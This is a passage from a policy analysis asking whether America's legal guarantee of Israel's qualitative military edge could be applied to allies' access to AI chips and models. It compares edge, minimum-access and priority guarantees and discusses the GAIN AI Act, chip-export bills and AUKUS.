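In AI, commercial pressure can also lead countries to accept a lower rank. CSIS describes how this would have worked under the January 2025 framework. A Malaysian company borrows billions to build a data center for the newest chips, but its loan payments fall due while the building stands empty and the company waits for approval as a national operator. It rents the building to an American cloud company that already has approval. Local customers build their software on the American company's tools, and after a few years, switching would mean moving their data,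 rewriting programs and retraining staff. The customers end up relying on an American supplier, though their government never decided that they should.

A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments would join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't." Cohere sells alternatives to American models and so has an interest in this view, but it fits what the EU did in June.

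### What keeps a ranking stable

Countries are less likely to switch suppliers when the best product is far better than its nearest substitute. CSIS expected the 2025 framework to last only while complying was less burdensome than switching and while Chinese and other alternatives stayed weak. In early 2025 Nvidia's chips were six to eight times as fast as Huawei's by one measure, so countries had reason to tolerate a low rank for chips. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so an ally that Washington denies a model for a year will probably find a substitute within that time. Ranking countries by access to models is therefore likely to be less stable than ranking them by access to chips, except in areas such as cybersecurity, where open-weight models lag further behind.

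Clear criteria also help, because a government that knows what it must do can improve its export enforcement or remove Chinese equipment. But they show the government exactly how low it ranks, and CSIS thought middle-tier countries would resent the framework as a public reminder that no investment could put them in the top tier. Individual approvals hide the ranking and cause less embarrassment, but they give the ally no reason to expect the same treatment next year.

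The June order had no criteria for countries. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, told Axios that the order's abruptness showed decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind the administration's program to export American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

The chance to move up a tier gives lower-ranked states a reason to cooperate, and without it a fixed limit gets harder to accept every year. Under the 2025 framework, a middle-tier country could have filled its cap early and then waited until after 2027 for more, while its share of the world's computing power shrank. CSIS proposed reviewing the limits every year and creating a higher middle tier for countries that enforced export controls well.

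Promoting one ally also creates problems because it changes the position of the others. Once the UAE moved up, Saudi Arabia had a precedent to cite, and if most countries eventually qualify, the ranking no longer puts anyone ahead. Tiered access can still work in that case, since its purpose may simply be to keep technology away from China. The edge guarantee offers no comparable way to move up. Even if Saudi Arabia cut every tie with China and recognized Israel, American law would still forbid any certified sale to it that harmed Israel's edge.

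## Is the edge guarantee a good model for AI?

The best argument for copying the edge guarantee is that it has lasted. Keeping Israel militarily ahead has been American policy since the 1973 war and law since 2008. The promise has not forced Washington to cut off Israel's neighbors, and Saudi Arabia has ordered more than 200 American F-15s since 1978. But it requires officials to explain, for each large sale to them, how Israel will cope with it, and Israel can use that requirement to ask for something in return.

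Allies that depend on American AI have no such guarantee. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, with no exemptions. The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* points out that the order covered even Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

An edge guarantee should in some ways work better for AI than for aircraft. A provider can change or withdraw a hosted model after delivery. Few companies make the best chips, and officials can measure their combined computing power in a single unit. Congress could name an ally, define its edge in AI, and require a finding before each large chip license or model release in the ally's region.

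Such a law would work only if five things were true:

1. Officials can define and measure a lead in AI about as well as a lead in weapons.
2. Washington controls what AI the other states can get.
3. A lead lasts longer than the government takes to review it.
4. The states that the promise puts behind will tolerate it.
5. The law binds an administration that both wants a sale and certifies that the sale is harmless.

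### What the existing law already covers

Congress would need a new law to apply the edge guarantee to AI. The U.S. Code requires a QME determination only when the president certifies a large sale of "defense articles or defense services" to a Middle Eastern buyer. These are weapons, military equipment and related help, which the State Department licenses under arms export law. Data center chips are exported under commercial export law, so their sale does not require a determination.

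| What a Gulf government buys | Does the sale need a QME determination? |
|---|---|
| AI chips for a data center | No |
| A subscription to a hosted model | No |
| Nothing, because it downloads an open-weight model | No |
| Drones with built-in target recognition | Yes, above the dollar thresholds |
| An American firm's help in fitting a model into a fighter's planning system | Probably, from $50 million |

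Target-recognition software inside a drone is part of the drone, so officials have to consider it when they explain how Israel could respond. The fighter-planning contract is a closer case. The State Department's arms regulations treat help with using or modifying a weapon as a defense service, so the American firm would probably need an arms export license. But if Saudi engineers connected the same model to the same system themselves, no American official would have to make a finding.

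According to Chicago Policy Review, the Pentagon's own contracts with four leading AI companies are worth up to $200 million each. A much smaller force could buy a useful military AI service for less than $50 million, which is too small a sale to require certification to Congress.

The recurring assessment of Israel's edge is broader, because it does not depend on a sale. The legal definition of the edge includes intelligence, surveillance, command and control, which are among the first things AI improves. If Saudi Arabia used a data center to sort intercepted messages, officials could count that as eroding Israel's edge. But the law requires them to use the assessment when they review arms sales. They could respond by limiting Saudi Arabia's next fighter order or by giving Israel more arms, but the Commerce Department would not have to block any chip exports.

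American assurances to Israel are similar. After President Trump promised Saudi Arabia the F-35, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that Washington would preserve Israel's edge in "everything related to supplying weapons and military systems", according to Responsible Statecraft.

The president decides what counts as a defense article, so in theory he could close the gap without Congress. But putting AI chips on the munitions list would also subject sales to Japan and Germany to arms licensing, so in practice an AI edge for Israel would need a new law. Without one, the existing determination will cover less of what determines a weapon's performance as software and computing power that the buyer gets separately account for more of it.

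### Measuring a lead in AI

Analysts can compare two fighter jets years before delivery because range, radar and weapons load change slowly, but comparing two countries' AI would be much harder. The Jerusalem Post argues that Israeli planners can no longer judge a neighbor mainly by its platforms and purchase announcements, and also need to know where its software came from, what data the software can use and how quickly the models change. An American licensing officer would see little of this information.

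But the definition of Israel's edge contains no number either, so it would be unfair to hold AI to a higher standard than weapons. AI is easier to measure in some respects. Total processing performance (TPP) roughly measures computing power, and government institutes in Britain and the United States test how well different models attack the same simulated network.

These measures work for a stock of chips or a single skill, but they don't measure the ability to win with few losses, which is what Congress promised Israel. Suppose a Saudi data center holds 100,000 H100 chips and rents 90,000 of them to American companies. In peacetime the Saudi military could use at most 10,000. If the government seized the building during a war, it might have all 100,000. An official comparing Saudi Arabia with Israel could defend either number, and the choice might decide which country was ahead. Fighter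 jets don't raise this problem because states don't rent most of them to foreign companies.

### Control over the supply

Washington can stop anyone from buying an F-35. It has less control over AI because private companies build the models and want to sell them everywhere. Chicago Policy Review calls this control "indirect and incomplete". The government can restrict chips and use licenses and its own contracts to influence developers, but it has the least control once a capability has spread. A state that cannot get the best hosted model can download one that is months behind it.

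The United States never controlled the whole arms trade. The Gulf states bought British, French and Chinese weapons, and Israel still stayed ahead. An AI guarantee could also survive competition from other suppliers if their products were clearly worse, as they still are for chips. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) found that supporters of strict controls thought a temporary lead was enough to justify them, but Winter-Levy warned that the American position might not last.

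Whether the buyer owns its chips or rents their use also matters. IFP, a Washington research institute, notes that a company that sells chips outright can no longer monitor or control them once they cross the border. The UAE can now import unlimited chips for its government without a license, so Washington has already given up part of the control that a guarantee would need.

An edge guarantee limits what the US government approves for an ally's neighbors, but it does not oblige private companies to serve the ally. In 2025 Microsoft cut off services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry without needing US government approval, and a rule against selling to Riyadh would not have reversed that decision. To promise Israel a lead in AI, Washington would need the power to make companies sell to Israel as well as the power to stop them from selling to its neighbors.

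### A lead shorter than the review

The four-year cycle of reports on Israel's edge suits fighters, but a lead in models lasts months.

Supporters of a guarantee could say that the review schedule is only a detail of the 2008 law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act in days, and Congress could order a review every quarter. The ally also does not need to keep the same lead forever. Israel's lead in F-15s ended, but by then it was getting the F-35. An ally that received every new model a few months early would always be slightly ahead.

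Receiving models early would keep an ally ahead, but requiring a finding before each sale would still work badly. The private and formal reviews of a large Gulf arms sale together take 50 to 70 days. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 in September, so a review that long would have lasted for much of the time that Mythos 5 was the newest version. A finding about a fighter remains roughly accurate until the next major upgrade, but the provider of a hosted model can change it overnight, so a finding about the June version would not cover an August update.

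Chips suit the QME review schedule better, since a country needs money, electricity and factory capacity to catch up. If Congress wanted to copy any part of the QME process, licenses for very large chip orders would be the best place to apply it.

### What makes the neighbors tolerate it

Gulf governments might also accept a ranking of allies' access to AI, since they have tolerated Israel's military edge for decades and lower-ranked allies mostly complain but remain allies.

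The Gulf states had reasons to accept second-best American weapons, but those reasons are weaker for AI. They expected American forces to defend them, so the quality of their own weapons mattered less. American forces can't make up for weaker software at a bank or power company in the same way. And when Saudi Arabia wanted a better fighter, the alternatives cost billions and took years to arrive, while an open-weight model can be downloaded for free.

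Washington also needs more from the states it would rank lower in AI than it did when it sold them weapons. The United States did not need Saudi land or electricity to build the F-15, but American companies want Gulf sites and power for AI, and Trump wants Gulf investment. An AI law that guaranteed Israel a permanent lead would insult the states hosting some of the largest planned American data centers.

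A guarantee limited to one small, threatened country is easier to tolerate than a general system of such guarantees. Israel's case rests on its size and its past wars with its neighbors. If Washington promised Greece an edge in AI, Turkey would ask why Greece was favored, and South Korea might ask the same if Japan received such a promise.

### A seller who certifies its own sales

The same administration that wants to sell a weapon to Saudi Arabia also tells Congress that the sale will not hurt Israel. No administration is on record as formally refusing a sale because it would hurt Israel. The president promised Saudi Arabia F-35s ten months before his officials certified the sale.

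Israel has other protections besides the certificate. In addition to the consultations and classified reports, The Jerusalem Post (2026) lists executive agreements between the two governments. The law also provides a late check on government-to-government sales. If the chair and the senior opposition member of either foreign affairs committee jointly request it, the president must give 30 days' notice before the weapons ship, and Congress can still pass a law to stop the shipment.

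The edge guarantee's protections depend on members of Congress who care enough about Israel to use them. Fewer members would defend a promise to Poland about AI, and Congress does not yet review chip exports.

The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block certain licenses for advanced chips, much as it can block arms sales. The bill would also stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026). In July, an article on Senator Jim Banks's website (2026) reported that Senate leaders would include the act, with two other chip bills, in a package of changes to the annual defense bill. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

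Congress has not yet passed the bill. It covers China and other "countries of concern", so it would probably not give Congress a vote on chips for Riyadh or Abu Dhabi. But it would create a procedure that a later Congress could extend to them.

An ally cannot enforce a promise of this kind by itself. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in American courts and won an injunction, though another court declined to suspend the Pentagon's action during the case. Tech Policy Press points out that a foreign military customer has no such recourse. Congress can require an administration to consult, explain itself and report, and these requirements have helped Israel somewhat, but they have not stopped a president who had already decided to sell.

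### Three kinds of promise

Besides an edge guarantee, Washington could offer an access guarantee, which would promise an ally a minimum level of access but no lead over others. Or it could offer priority in time, which would give the ally each new product before others get it.

| | Edge guarantee | Access guarantee | Priority in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must measure | The ally's capability and everyone else's | The ally's capability | Delivery dates |
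| Effect on sales to others | A lasting limit | None, unless supplies run short | A delay |
| Can two rivals both have it against each other? | No | Yes | No, but they can share first place |

The last row follows from simple logic. Let *a* and *b* stand for the capabilities of two rivals. If Washington promises each rival superiority over the other, it must keep both *a* > *b* and *b* > *a*, which is impossible however much it sells. The same problem arises with three allies if Washington promises *a* > *b*, *b* > *c* and *c* > *a*. A set of edge guarantees is consistent only if the promises do not form a cycle.

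If defense were much easier than attack, two rivals might each be able to repel the other's attack. But the definition of a qualitative military edge in American law also requires equipment superior to the opponent's, and only one of them can have that.

Guarantees of a minimum level of access don't contradict each other. Washington can promise three allies the same minimum, then add a fourth without breaking its promise to the first three. The only limit is supply. If American companies can spare 100,000 chips a year, they can guarantee 20,000 each to five countries but not to six. Supply also limits access to hosted models, though less sharply, since the same chips can serve many users in turn.

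Several allies can also share an edge over an outsider such as China. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. The difficulty starts when allies want to be ahead of one another.

### Three allies, one of them newly upgraded

Alder, Birch and Cedar are three hypothetical friendly states in one region. Alder, the traditional favorite, has 120,000 advanced chips, Birch has 50,000 and Cedar has 40,000. Washington then upgrades Cedar, as it upgraded the UAE in July 2026, and Cedar orders 160,000 more. For simplicity, this example assumes that the number of chips measures military strength.

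If Alder holds an edge guarantee like Israel's, officials must consider possible coalitions. If they approve Cedar's order, Birch and Cedar together would have 250,000 chips. Officials could cut the order to fewer than 30,000 chips, which would make the upgrade nearly worthless, or approve it and help Alder reach more than 250,000, over twice what it has now. If Birch then asks for the same treatment and also reaches 200,000, Alder would need more than 400,000. The three states' total would grow from 210,000 chips to over 800,000, and Alder would be only just ahead of the other two combined. Washington also could not give Birch or Cedar an edge over Alder, whatever they offered in return.

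Now suppose Washington instead promises each ally in its top group the right to buy enough chips to have at least 50,000. Alder and Birch already have that many. The upgrade extends the promise to Cedar, so Washington must let it buy 10,000 more. Washington may approve the rest of Cedar's order but does not have to.

| State | Chips before | After, with an edge guarantee for Alder | After, with a minimum of 50,000 |
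|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 120,000 | More than 250,000 | 120,000 |
| Birch | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Cedar | 40,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Alder would dislike this result, since it would fall from first place to second and have no legal complaint. Israel would probably reject such a promise as a replacement for its edge in weapons. Washington could reduce this loss by setting the minimum at a share of the largest stock, say half. Cedar's 200,000 would then entitle Birch to a total of 100,000, and the process would stop there, because Birch's purchase would not raise the largest stock.

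If priority means earlier access, Alder and Birch might get each new model on its release day and Cedar six months later. The upgrade moves Cedar to release day too. Alder loses its head start over Cedar but keeps what it gained from earlier head starts, such as repairs to its power grid's software. Alder can ask for compensation, but its options are limited because it cannot get a model before the developer has finished it.

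Priority for one buyer hurts the others more when the product is scarce. Suppose the manufacturer can spare 40,000 chips a quarter for the region. Cedar's order alone would take a year to fill. If Alder has priority and orders 80,000, Cedar's deliveries start after six months and finish after 18.

### Priority for American buyers

The most detailed recent attempt to write priority into law favored Americans. In September 2025 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2025), an exporter applying to sell advanced chips to an embargoed country or a "country of concern" would have had to certify several things:

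- American buyers had at least 15 business days to buy the chips on the same terms, and the exporter gave them preference.
- The exporter had no backlog of American orders for those or comparable chips.
- The sale would not create a backlog or take production capacity from Americans.
- Foreign buyers got no better price or terms than Americans.

Without the certificate, BIS would have had to refuse the license. A country was "of concern" if the director of national intelligence judged that it hosted or planned to host a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country.

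Here too, the certifier would have had an interest in the sale, since the exporter vouched for itself. But the act called for penalties for misrepresentation and would have created a portal where American buyers could see planned sales and ask for the chips, so customers could have contradicted an exporter who lied. The QME determination has no such check, because its reasoning is classified and the rival buyer is not the one harmed. A priority rule for allies could include a similar portal.

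The amendment would have exempted countries in three of BIS's favored groups from its license requirement, without ranking allies against one another. Israel was in one of those groups. The UAE was in none at the time but joined one in July 2026. If the amendment had become law, BIS would have lifted a statutory requirement for the UAE just by changing its own list.

The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its defense bill in October 2025 (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren said the act would keep small businesses and startups from having to "wait in line behind China's tech giants" (Senate Banking Committee, *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*). Supporters included Microsoft, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it (Nextgov, *Bill prioritizing American customers for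 AI chips not expected to make it*, 2025).

The White House also opposed the GAIN AI Act. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* reports that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, urged Republican senators to drop it because it would undermine the plan to flood world markets with American technology. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argues that the act would revive key features of the January 2025 framework and cover even older chips.

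The House version had no such provision, and negotiators left the act out of the final bill (Transport Topics, *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*). Trump signed the bill on December 18 (Holland & Knight, 2025). A year later, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive at a hearing that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against the act.

If American customers could not get legal priority over buyers in China, an ally would find it harder to get priority over another friendly state. Israel might be the exception, because it has far more support in Congress than any other candidate.

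### Putting close allies first

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington research institute, wants the Commerce Department to give close allies priority as a matter of policy. FDD's *American AI Exports Program* (2025), a comment on a federal program to promote American AI abroad, recommends favoring "frontline democracies." It calls Israel the ideal trusted partner, citing the country's combat-tested AI, and also lists Ukraine, Japan and South Korea.

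In comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security in May 2025, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) proposed criteria for giving countries priority access to computing power. FDD does not ask Washington to keep Saudi Arabia below Israel, so its proposal offers priority without an edge guarantee. Most of the criteria concern conduct: how a government screens foreign investment, whether its export controls match America's, and how it protects university research. A Gulf state could meet these in time, although FDD warned about Chinese-funded AI research at Gulf universities. The criteria also include alignment with American foreign policy, which would give Washington wide discretion over which countries qualify.

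Other institutes want the opposite order. IFP would direct the export program's money to countries where American and Chinese companies are competing, such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, and avoid subsidizing markets like the European Union, where American firms are already strong. The two main federal lenders have about $305 billion for all their projects over six years, while large American cloud companies expect to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) also favors "swing markets" and would have selected treaty allies join the program on a reciprocal basis.

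The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because FDD is mainly concerned with who should receive sensitive technology, and IFP with where a dollar of subsidy changes the outcome. The United States could give Japan the best models first but put it last for loans. An edge guarantee would make it harder to separate access from subsidies, because a subsidized data center in Egypt would also count toward the regional balance.

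### Promising allies a minimum

The framework proposed in Chicago Policy Review is closer to a guarantee of access than of an edge, though it sets no minimum level of access. Washington would decide in advance how it sets and withdraws each ally's access, with separate rules for hosted models and for transfers of model weights. In return, allies with better access would adopt common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control who uses the models and limit how the models are passed on. Washington would withdraw access only in emergencies.

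Much would depend on how the framework defined an emergency. A promised 30-day notice period would have been longer than the June order itself, which ended after 18 days. But the government would surely insist on an exception for urgent threats, and in 2026 it repeatedly used the emergency exception for arms sales to the Middle East.

*Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant 2026), a report for an Australian institute, argues that Australia should seek the same models that the United States uses at home, without restrictions, and reliable computing power on Australian soil for sensitive work. This would give Australia parity with the United States, which, unlike an edge over other countries, any number of allies can have at once. But the United States could then no longer reserve models for itself, as it did for a time in 2026 when it limited Mythos 5 to American organizations.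 Merchant also doubts that holding a copy of the weights would be enough, since Australia would fall behind without the next version.

Merchant's legal model comes from AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. Washington certified that Australia's export controls were comparable to its own, which made Australia eligible for license-free defense trade. Merchant proposes a similar exemption from any American export controls on advanced AI models. The arrangement is a good precedent for AI because eligibility depends on a country's own conduct rather than on staying ahead of others. Britain can qualify too without weakening Australia's position.

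License-free trade lets allies buy and sell, but it doesn't give them a place in American research programs. Sofi (2026) gives an example in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out*, published by War on the Rocks in March. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, combines the Energy Department's supercomputers into a platform for AI research. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, all American, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. The order sets detailed terms for companies to use the machines, but it has only one sentence about possible collaboration with foreign partners, "to the extent appropriate".

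Sofi argues that Australia and Britain need computers of this size to train military AI, such as models that interpret sonar. They can build their own over several years, rent from commercial clouds under separately negotiated security terms, or hope for occasional access to American machines. Sofi proposes offering both governments the kind of research agreement that American companies already get. Washington would approve agreed defense projects in advance, review exploratory ones case by case, and notify Congress of large allocations. Models trained on Australian submarine data would remain under Australian control.

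"Locked out" may be too strong, since the order permits foreign collaboration and Sofi was writing three months after the first agreements. Collaboration also faces practical obstacles because the United States and Australia do not recognize each other's security clearances. But the complaint identifies a real gap in AUKUS. Its members made it easier to share finished defense technology without promising one another the computers needed to develop it.

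Even a signed agreement between governments may not guarantee access. Merchant notes that the United States suspended a technology agreement with Britain over unrelated trade issues. Britain fared worse after the Second World War. The two countries had worked together on the atomic bomb, and President Roosevelt had agreed with Winston Churchill that full collaboration should continue after the war, but Congress ended it by law in 1946. The Economist notes that full cooperation resumed much later, after Britain had shown it could build its own bomb.
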